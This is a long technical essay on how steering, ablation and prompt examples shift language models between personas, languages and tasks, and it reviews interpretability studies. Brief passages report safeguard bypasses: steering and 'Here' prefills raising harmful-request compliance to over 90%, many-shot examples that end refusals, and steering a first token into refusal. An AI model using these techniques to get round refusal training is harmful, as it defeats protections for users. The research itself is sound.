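Raising the strength m by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the log odds everywhere on this grid. This raises the probability by 5 percentage points at a crossover, but by less than half a point with no steering and no examples. A prompt that already leaves a model undecided between two frames is therefore much easier to tip, and an experimenter who tests an intervention only on clear prompts will underestimate its effect.

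The formula predicts that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount, *a·m*, however many examples the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret *a·m* as a change in the prior. But the formula only adds *a·m* to the other terms, so it would look the same if steering acted as extra evidence or favoured certain answers directly.

### The test on yes-or-no questions

To test this, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" suited the persona on half of them and "No" on the other half, so a model that had merely become more agreeable would match the persona only half the time. The experimenters could read the exact probability of each answer from the logits, unlike with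 the open-ended answers in Lu and colleagues' role test.

They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and combined each number with 29 steering strengths. For every combination, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples. This produced 725 averages per persona and model, to which they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α. They checked the predictions on strengths they had left out of the fitting, usually three neighbouring ones at a time.

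| Model | Correlation of predicted and actual probabilities | Correlation of predicted and actual crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A formula with only four fitted numbers predicts hundreds of averages this well, which is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in log odds. The correlations in the first column are an easier test than they seem, because the models match the persona almost every time in much of the grid, and most of the strengths left out of the fitting lie between strengths used in it. Another S-shaped formula might have done nearly as well. The crossovers are a harder test because they depend on the part of the grid where behaviour changes.

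The formula also worked for Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which adopted the personas after only a few examples, and for financial news with swapped sentiment labels (0.96). It worked less well for traits that the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science (0.87).

The formula covers only two frames, so it can't predict which of several fallback languages or speakers will take over. In Phi-4-mini, another small model, steering had no clear effect. The model may not represent the personas as directions, or the method may have failed to find them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held between strengths of −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability drifted towards 50 percent even after many examples, probably because the steering had pushed the model's activity beyond anything ordinary text produces. A model exactly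 at the crossover also scores 50 percent, so that result could mean either an even balance between two personas or broken answers. An experimenter can tell which by adding examples, which should raise the probability at a crossover but not in a broken model.

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) looks at more than two alternatives. A model was asked to rate a story for six emotions, on a scale from 0 to 10, after each sentence. The ratings followed smooth paths, moving away from happiness when the hero fell into a hole and back towards it when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Steering towards happiness shifted the path. But the ratings concern the story, not the model's own task or persona. Each rating is also an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the model's probabilities for them, so a model that split its probability evenly between 0 and 10 would produce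 the same rating as one that put it all on 5.

### What "sudden" can mean

The formula from Bigelow and colleagues contains no jump, although they describe the shifts between personas as sudden. The log odds rise steadily with m, and the sigmoid concentrates most of the change in probability in the middle of the range. How abrupt the shift looks also depends on the axis. In the invented example without steering, the probability climbs from 12 to 88 percent between 16 and 144 examples. On a logarithmic axis, which is common for such plots, that wide range takes up the same width as the range from 1 to 9 examples.

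The way the output is chosen also makes shifts more abrupt. If software always picks the most likely token, a model with two possible answers switches from one to the other as soon as the second answer's probability passes 50 percent, even though that probability has barely changed. If a study records one answer at each strength of the intervention, its results will therefore show a flip whether or not anything inside the model changed abruptly.

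Averaging can do the opposite, making real jumps look smooth. In the invented case with 16 examples in the prompt, the average probability over 100 prompts could arise in two quite different ways.

| Strength | Average | If every prompt follows the same slope | If each prompt flips at its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | all 100 prompts at 12% | 12 prompts at 100%, 88 at 0% |
| 1 | 50% | all 100 prompts at 50% | 50 prompts at 100%, 50 at 0% |
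| 2 | 88% | all 100 prompts at 88% | 88 prompts at 100%, 12 at 0% |

With a suitable spread of thresholds, the two averages agree at every strength, not only at these three, so the two cases can't be distinguished by fitting averages. There could also be intermediate cases, in which each prompt follows a slope much steeper than the average. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages and note that their formula describes these better than the raw data. Either different thresholds across prompts or noise in single prompts would explain this.

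To decide the question, an experimenter would record the probability of each frame's answer at many closely spaced intervention strengths, separately for each prompt. At the strength where the average probability is 50 percent, the individual probabilities would cluster around 50 percent if all prompts shared a slope, and near 0 and 100 percent if each had its own threshold. For longer answers, the experimenter would have to sample many answers per prompt, because one can't tell from a single answer whether its probability was 50 or 100 percent.

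Even when prompts are kept separate, a steep sigmoid and a blurred jump look alike in probability. Log odds distinguish them better. Under the belief model, log odds follow a straight line as strength increases. If the model has a threshold, they should stay nearly level, change quickly and then level off again.

### Regions with sharp borders

An account from 2024 predicts the level stretches. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They recorded the residual stream at that word after the first layer, calling it A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by a mixture:

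A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1

At each value, they measured how far the final residual stream had moved from its original position. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the residual stream hardly moved at first, then moved quickly, then hardly moved again. For two prompts about a dusty book, one with a cloud of "mist" and the other with a cloud of "dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains *stable regions*, within which changes have little effect on the output, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

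For the dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the difference in logit between the two prompts' most likely next words. This difference, which is the log odds of one word against the other, was also flat, then steep, then flat. The sigmoid can't explain that shape, so this is evidence against a steady change in log odds, at least for changes made so early in the network.

In 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the borders were sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models had almost none. A typical curve could grow sharper merely because the jumps of different pairs had moved closer together, so Janiak and colleagues also measured the steepest slope of each pair's own curve. That slope doesn't depend on where the jump falls, and it rose as well.

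The borders seem to form gradually. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the procedure in GPT-2 Large and found that each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the change between them sharper. The plateaus disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs constant, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Some pairs of prompts had no plateaus.

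These results may explain part of the disagreement with the belief model. An intervention has a smoother effect when fewer layers follow it, and Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32, not after the first layer. Their averages could also have smoothed out any borders that remained. Nobody has yet run both analyses on the same prompts and layers.

Most of these borders are not borders between frames, however. A street that "was very" and a street that "was in" call for different next words, but the task, language, speaker and situation stay the same. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, come closer by testing directions with a recognisable meaning, such as wealth, gender or language. They rotated the activity at an early layer towards a direction until the change near the end of the network passed a set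 level, and called the angle needed the plateau-breaking angle. If the model reacted only to the size of a change, an even mixture of two directions would need as large a push as either alone, once the two are put on the same scale. They describe departures from this with an exponent *p*:

x^p + y^p = 1

Here x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push that is enough along that direction alone. An exponent of 2 means that only the size of the push matters. The exponent was about 2 for random directions and averaged about 2.3 for meaningful ones across six models. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B it was 2.4, so an even mixture needs a push about 6 percent larger than a single direction. The model is more sensitive to meaningful directions than to blends of them, as expected if it suppresses noise but lets recognisable content through. The effect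 is consistent but small, so it can't by itself explain why a modest intervention would change a frame.

### Borders between languages and between answers

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about frames. The researchers moved a model's activation vector around a circle, which keeps its length constant, and measured how quickly the activations a few layers later changed. Vectors from real text lay in *basins*, regions where the later activations changed slowly. Most pairs of these vectors had a barrier between them, where the later activations changed quickly. Artificial vectors with the same average and spread mostly shared a single basin.

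In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text each had their own basin. The English basin was the largest, which fits earlier signs that English is the default language of such models. When Finlayson and colleagues moved the model's activity on an English text towards Chinese, the most likely next token changed from English to Chinese as the activity passed from one basin to the next.

If steering works by moving the model's activity across a boundary, the best steering strength should differ from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the steered model's most likely next token was Chinese.

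| How they set the strength | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference between the languages' averages | 59% | 59% |
| One strength for all tokens, tuned on Wikipedia | 68% | 75% |
| A strength for each token, aimed at the bottom of the next basin | 69% | 78% |
| The best strength for each token, chosen by its result | 79% | 82% |

No single setting came close to the last row on Wikipedia, which is good evidence that tokens have different thresholds and that averages can mislead. Knowing where the basins lie helped much less, closing about a tenth of the gap between the second and last rows on Wikipedia and about two fifths of it on other pages. The basins therefore reflect something that affects the output, but most of the variation in thresholds comes from something else. The test also covered only one token at a time, and a model that produces a Chinese token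 may not go on to give a competent answer in Chinese.

Finlayson and colleagues also show that steering a single token can have a lasting effect. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response, moving the model's activity into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused, and its activity mostly stayed in that basin over the following tokens without further steering. This is a single example, but the mechanism is plausible for frames in general because a model's first words influence the rest of its answer. A small change in the probability of one token can therefore decide the frame of a whole answer, even if that probability changes smoothly.

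The four studies that provide evidence for regions are only partly independent, since Heimersheim co-wrote three of them. They agree on the general pattern across several model families, although Janiak and colleagues note that Gemma is an exception to the pattern they found. Only Finlayson and colleagues connect the borders to a change of language or to refusal.

Ablation might also tip a model indirectly, by leaving its activity closer to a border. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied the handful of values in a network's activity that are vastly larger than the rest. They argue that these values keep ordinary activity away from the edges of the small regions within which a network behaves as a linear function. These regions are much smaller than stable regions. Janiak and colleagues found that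 hundreds or thousands of individual units can switch on or off while the activity crosses a single stable-region border.

In a small model trained on Shakespeare, 59 percent of predictions stayed the same when the input was changed slightly in ways designed to alter the predictions. Zeroing the four largest values lowered this to 2 percent, while zeroing four random values lowered it only to 57 percent. Zeroing the largest values also cut accuracy from 63 to 26 percent, so the model was damaged as well as unstable. After an ablation like this, a second intervention that would normally do nothing could have a large effect.

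### Damaged networks that gave other words

The idea that damage can move activity into the wrong basin is much older than language models. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, used it to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. People with the disorder may read "river" aloud as "ocean", which is wrong but related in meaning.

The network described in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) learned to convert the letters of 40 short words into meanings, each a pattern over 68 features such as having legs or being soft. Connections among the units for meaning let it correct its first attempt over several rounds. Each word's meaning became an *attractor*, a pattern towards which nearby patterns move. The starting patterns that end up there form its basin of attraction.

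"Cat" and "cot" share two letters, so they produced similar starting patterns, and the network needed its basins to separate them. Removing units or connections shifted the borders between basins. The starting pattern for "cat" could then fall into the basin for "cot", and the remaining connections would produce the meaning of "cot" just as they would normally have produced that of "cat". Damage at almost any point in the network made it confuse words that looked alike, words with related meanings, and words that were similar in both ways, all more often than chance.

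How often the damaged network gave another word depends partly on the scoring. Hinton and Shallice counted a response only if the pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other. They scored everything else as an omission, so no response could be a non-word. When all connections from the meaning units to the units that corrected them were removed, the network got 40 percent of words right and omitted the other 60 percent. In 92 percent of those omissions, the pattern was still nearest to the right category, such as animals or foods, which resembles degradation more than a switch to something else.

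An earlier, smaller network that Hinton built with Sejnowski in 1986 provides cleaner evidence. Removing single units made only 1.4 percent of its responses wrong, but 59 percent of those errors were the exact meaning of another word.

The comparison with language models has two weaknesses. A single wrong word is only an error of content, so for a frame shift the basins would have to correspond to whole tasks, languages or speakers. The mechanism also differs. Plaut and Shallice argue that a feed-forward network, in which activity passes through each unit once, can't form attractors. A transformer is such a network when it processes a token, although each layer can correct the activity a little, and its output becomes part of the input for the next token.

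Later work on damaged networks also suggests that the intervention alone doesn't determine the outcome. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, severed connections in a network that named animals and artefacts. The damage impaired naming of both categories when the network had been trained on one set of items, but impaired naming of artefacts more when it had been trained on another. If the same is true of language models, the same ablation could leave two models trained on different text in different fallback frames.

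## Interventions that create states no text would produce

A *natural state* is a pattern of internal activity that some ordinary text would produce. Training shapes a model's behaviour only in such states. If an intervention puts the model in any other state, its new behaviour may be an artefact that reveals little about how the model represents context. For example, a model that switches from Hindi to English after an ablation might do so through a mechanism that never operates when it processes Hindi text.

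### One head, two ablations

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how much can depend on the replacement value. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and used 2,000 token sequences of the form A, B, a short gap, then A again to look for features that respond to repetition. The strongest feature was also active on phrases such as "not too hot, not too cold". The experimenter then ablated the heads in that layer one at a time and measured how the feature's activity changed.

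| Head | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with its average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the feature's main source under zero ablation, but no head does under mean ablation. Only zero ablation removes head 3's average output, so most of the 57 percent fall must come from losing that constant part. The experimenter concluded that the fall was an artefact, because no head outputs exactly zero in training.

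That may be right, but the averages came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which repeat a token. If head 3 signals repetition, mean ablation would leave that signal in place. Averages from ordinary text without repeats would show which explanation is correct. The evidence is better when the methods agree, as they did for head 6. Ablating it reduced a different feature, for parallel phrasing, by about 30 percent with either replacement.

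### Dormant pathways

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a state divergent if it lies outside the range of natural states, and distinguishes harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless for most purposes if nothing later in the network responds to it, for example because the next layer multiplies the direction of the divergence by zero. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning units that stay inactive on natural inputs but affect the output when active.

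Their example is a network with four input numbers (a, b, c, d) and three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The difference between the classes' averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B input is ordinary steering.

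| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network assign both B inputs to A, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would count two successes. But the first success depends entirely on unit 3, which no natural input activates and which became active only because steering made the fourth number negative. Setting language neurons to negative values carries the same risk. Using averages is also risky, since the average of the two natural A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a sum of zero and the network would not assign it to A.

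A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score rises with unit 3 and with a number supplied by the context. The first steered input is still classified as A when that number is 0.5, but as C when it is 0.9, although no natural input would be classified as C at that value. A steered model could seem to have changed frame cleanly on short questions and then do something unrelated in a longer conversation.

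Interventions commonly produce states that diverge from natural ones, and Grant and colleagues found this in real models with three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and differences between averages. A simple geometric case shows why. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Divergence doesn't undermine a claim that a vector can make a model answer in Spanish, but it may undermine a claim that the model uses the same direction when it reads a request in Spanish.

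### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary model work through hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active under an intervention. The tasks were choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she". When an intervention produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

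An obvious way to detect a state that no text would produce is to measure its distance from the nearest natural state. Another method uses later neurons instead. It records each neuron's range on natural runs that end in the same answer, repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity.

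The table gives the range of AUC across models and tasks, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. It covers only interventions that produced the intended answer. In the interventions in the last column, every neuron's value stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
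| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving activity towards natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states often did worse than guessing as a detector, because successes through planted pathways tended to lie closer to those states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger push. An intervention can therefore stay close to natural activity where it is applied and still succeed through a planted pathway. The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because holding neurons in range partly undoes what Liu and Chen planted. No detector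 reliably passes the harder test in the last column.

Hidden pathways are a particular danger when an experimenter trains the intervention. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a direction such that copying only the activity along it from one run into another produces the intended answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5 percent.

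Results from unmodified models are more reassuring. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on verbs relied heavily on such neurons when the search had to avoid the direction that normally works. But the same check detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted pathways that were visible only in combinations, so the low rates don't rule out such pathways. The tasks also involve choosing between two words, which is much simpler than a change of task or speaker.

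### When a part does more than the whole

Copying a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a state made of two numbers to explain how this can happen. Suppose the states in the source and destination runs differ by (1, 0), and the output depends on the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Copying only the part along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis adds about (0.854, 0.354), which changes the output by 1.207. This changes the second number even though it is the same in both runs. Copying the whole state also adds the rest of the difference, (0.146, −0.354), which cancels that change.

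A training objective that rewards a larger effect favours directions that create states no text would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of copying a learned direction with the total effect, the change in the log odds of two answers when the whole input is replaced. Copying the entire final state always gives exactly the total effect. Copying the learned direction gave a larger effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where any single direction could do so, with a median of 1.6 to 3 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the total effect instead, the result was typically within 3 percent of it, so the excess comes mostly from the objective rather than from isolating the concept more cleanly.

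In six small models, copying the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one test, the model had to judge whether a film review containing "I cherished it" was positive or negative. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 from a second review produced 9 percent of the total effect, while copying the learned direction produced 86 percent. Nearly all of this difference disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their original values. The direction therefore worked mainly by increasing later attention to the verb, which the natural difference between the two reviews hardly does.

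Suppose a learned direction turns summarisation into translation, but copying the whole state from a translation run to the same place does not. The direction can then control the task, but the model may not normally represent the task there. Comparing against a whole-state copy takes little compute and no training, but it is imperfect because the copied state still sits among unchanged activity from the summarisation run. In one model, copying the states of two words produced about 120 percent of the total effect.

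Most steering vectors in studies of frame shifts are differences between averages, which involve no such training. But researchers often choose the steering strength by its effect, which can inflate the result in a similar way.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component also changes what later components do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied *self-repair*, where these changes offset part of the loss. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in models from several families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

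Part of self-repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so everything left counts for more. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and removing a head takes away 0.5 but shrinks the divisor by 2 percent. The new logit is 9.5 / 0.98 ≈ 9.69, so rescaling restores about 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling accounts for 30 percent of self-repair. They also tested one head in a small model on the tokens it helped most. The divisor shrank every time they replaced the head's output with zeros, 99 percent of the time when they used averages, and 91 percent of the time when they used outputs from other text.

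Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes later neurons to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Self-repair can hide a frame shift. Removing the head that normally selects the task may change nothing, because a later head selects it instead. Similarly, if two heads can each make a model answer in Italian, the model may still do so after one is removed.

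Overcorrection can instead produce a frame shift that misleads the experimenter about its cause. In an invented case, Italian leads English by 0.5 in logits. A head raises English by 2 relative to Italian, and later neurons respond by raising Italian by 3 relative to English. Removing the head removes both contributions, so English now leads by 0.5 and the output switches to English. The experimenter would probably conclude that the head had supported Italian, when it had supported English. Rescaling alone can't cause such a switch, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, but it can make the new leader look more dominant.

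One way to check is to repeat the ablation while holding later components at their values from the unmodified run. If the output still switches, the head's own contribution is enough to explain the switch. If not, the switch depends on how later components responded. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed. They measured only direct effects on the next token, so it is unknown how often self-repair affects a whole task or persona.

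### Whether a prompt could produce the same state

Two results seem to conflict on whether steering can do what a prompt does. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the same residual-stream state as steering. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that suitable steering can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect on attention.

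The first theorem relies on the fact that prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Steering shifts one of these points by a vector, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero. Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and for differences between averages. An experimenter could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would then differ at the next. The proof assumes a model built from smooth functions, with random initial weights and unlimited numerical precision.

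The second theorem concerns a single attention head, whose output is a weighted average over tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they would contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20, with a total weight of 4. Steering can reproduce both numbers by giving the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 5. This requires a direction that changes how much attention the token gets without changing the information it carries, and Zhu and Zhu assume that one exists.

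| | Mishra and colleagues | Zhu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | the whole residual stream at a token | the output of one attention head |
| Compared with | every possible prompt | one particular addition to the prompt |
| Steering vector | random, a difference between averages, or forced to match at one token | constructed for that head, prompt and context |
| Rest of the model | runs normally, with steering at every token | held fixed |

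Both theorems can be true because many different states give the same head output. The steered token can be in a state that no prompt produces, while the head attending to it outputs exactly what it would with the longer prompt. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that this match holds for the whole model. They show that the error grows as the attending token's state moves away from the one used to build the vector. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens.

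We can infer very little about a model's behaviour from the fact that no text produces exactly the same internal state as steering. The first theorem also applies to a steering vector far too weak to change a single word. A model's probabilities also vary continuously with its internal activity, so a steered state close enough to a natural one gives nearly the same output. The important question is how close the two states are, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

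Their experiments provide some evidence about how far steered activity is from the activity that prompts produce. They searched, token by token, for a prompt of the same length as the original that would produce its steered activity. None matched, and choosing the nearest token each time mostly gave back the original prompt. They also placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activity moved further from the steered activity. However, the examples differ from steering in many ways unrelated to refusal, so one would expect greater distance even if the part of the activity that controls refusal were the same.

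Similar behaviour under a prompt and under steering can also have different causes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally complied with 4 percent of harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues raised this to 93 percent by forcing its answers to begin with "Here", and to 99 percent by steering. In a version trained to resist manipulation of its internal activity, the forced word had no effect, but steering still raised compliance from 0 to 91 percent.

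Zhu and Zhu also steered only the last token of the prompt and found that this often kept much of the effect of steering every token while harming other abilities less. It could even influence how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Single-token steering doesn't act directly on later tokens, although the altered token can still affect them, so a frame shift is less likely to be an artefact of constant interference.

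### Comparing with a natural prompt

The most practical way to test a suspected frame shift is to run the unmodified model on a prompt that would ordinarily call for the new frame, then compare that run with the modified model's. If an ablated model gives synonyms when asked for antonyms, the experimenter asks the unmodified model for synonyms of the same words. The experimenter checks whether the two runs produce the same words and similar mistakes, then compares their internal activity.

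Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, provide a suitable measure. They treat a prompt as an intervention whose effect is the change it causes in internal activity, and calculate:

relative error = length of (change from prompt − change from steering) ÷ length of (change from prompt)

The relative error is 0 if steering changes the activity exactly as the prompt does, and 1 if there is no steering. A value above 1 therefore means the steered state is further from the prompted state than the unmodified state is. The error is calculated on the same response text in both runs, because different words would themselves produce different activity.

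The toy model of the Italian letter shows why the output alone is not enough. In the natural comparison, the English request moves the final vector from (2, 3) to (−4, 3).

| Run on the Italian request | Final vector | Relative error | Probability of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | (2, 3) | 1 | 12% |
| Zero ablation of the head | (−2, 2) | 0.37 | 88% |
| Steering at strength 0.5 | (−1, 3) | 0.5 | 73% |
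| Steering at strength 1 | (−4, 3) | 0 | 98% |
| Steering at strength 3 | (−16, 3) | 2 | over 99.9% |

The strongest steering produces English output most reliably, but it also puts the model in the internal state least like the one an English request would produce.

No intervention on a real model will exactly match a state produced by text, so the experimenter needs to know how small an error counts as a match. Heyman and Vandeputte use the difference between equivalent prompts, such as two instructions that ask for sycophancy in different words. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they found that prompting for sycophancy changed activity strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas standard steering adds the same vector at every token. The relative error of standard steering was above 1 at the steered layer but fell below 1 in later layers, so the model had partly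 absorbed the unnatural change. Because later computation may be less unnatural than the state at the point of intervention, experimenters should compare later layers too.

They then trained steering to imitate the activity that a prompt produces, with a strength that varies from token to token. When this steering acted on every layer, its error from layer 10 onwards was smaller than the difference in activity between equivalent prompts. It also worked well. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up), with each method's strength set to make its text as coherent as prompted text.

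| Model | Difference between averages, one layer | Steering trained to imitate prompts | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

This shows that a simple intervention can bring a model close to a state that a prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their intervention for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors do the same. For some instructions about format, training barely brought the model's activity closer to the activity the prompt produces. Training the steering to raise the probability of the right output usually worked better on these instructions, so a model can comply without closely reproducing the prompt's internal effect.

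If both the outputs and the later activity match the prompted run about as well as equivalent prompts match each other, the intervention has probably moved the model into a frame it ordinarily uses. If only the outputs match, it is still correct to describe the behaviour as a frame shift, but the behaviour is weak evidence about how the model represents that frame when it processes text. If no prompt comes close on either measure, as may be true of the mystical prose that extreme steering produces, the new behaviour may exist only under intervention. A random intervention of the same size should go through the same comparison, since some of the match could come from features that most runs share.

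## Where a model keeps its reading of the context

Suppose that ablating a few attention heads turns summaries into translations, and that the new outputs closely match what the unmodified model writes when someone asks for a translation. It is tempting to conclude that those heads represented the task. Written out, the argument is:

1. Removing the heads changed the frame.
2. The behaviour in the new frame is competent, so the ablation did not just damage the model.
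3. Therefore the heads represented the original frame.

Good controls can establish the first premise. The second is mostly about the rest of the model, which can evidently translate without these heads. We can't infer from either what the heads contributed. To do that, the argument needs the further, false premise that any part whose removal changes the frame must have represented it.

The heads may only have carried evidence for the frame, such as the presence of the word "briefly" in the request. If the model was nearly undecided between two frames, losing a little evidence would be enough to switch it to the other frame. A part of the model can also carry graded support for several tasks at once, like the task vectors in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. During training, the information in those vectors about which of K tasks applied rose towards log₂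 K bits, enough to identify the task.

The heads may instead have opened a gate to abilities that lie elsewhere. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) interpret persona vectors this way in *Where is the Mind?*. They argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly have taught a model its malicious answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the model could already produce such answers and the training gave access to them. A gate has to act at an earlier layer than those it controls, and they cite findings that persona steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has essentially no effect in late ones.

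Part of a model may also suppress a default behavior. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit that makes a model decline questions about unfamiliar names by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, that suppress this circuit. Removing those features should make the model decline questions about familiar names too, even though the features represent a familiar name and not the role of a willing assistant.

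Further experiments can separate some of these roles.

| Role of the part | If the experimenter removes it | If the experimenter copies it into a run in another frame |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the frame | the frame disappears, even on clear prompts | the original frame appears |
| Carries some evidence for it | the frame changes mainly on ambiguous prompts | the frame changes mainly on ambiguous prompts |
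| Opens a gate to it | the frame disappears, even on clear prompts | the original frame appears, if the copy goes in early enough |
| Holds back a default | the same default appears, whatever the original frame was | the default disappears, and the prompt determines what replaces it |

The table shows almost no difference between parts that represent a frame and parts that act as a gate to it, and the two may not differ much. A part that becomes active when the text requires a summary, and that causes the rest of the model to summarise, has most of the properties we would expect of a representation of the task.

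### Three accounts of how a frame lasts

A model writing a long answer has to keep the same frame for hundreds of tokens. It might store the frame in one place, such as the residual stream at a particular token. It might build the frame from evidence over many layers, with no single decisive point. Or it might infer the frame again from the earlier text at each new token, without storing it between tokens.

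The last account depends on how attention gives access to earlier text. At every token, each head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to this one, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The software stores both in the KV cache, so when the model reads earlier text, it uses what it computed when it first processed that text. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these connections to earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

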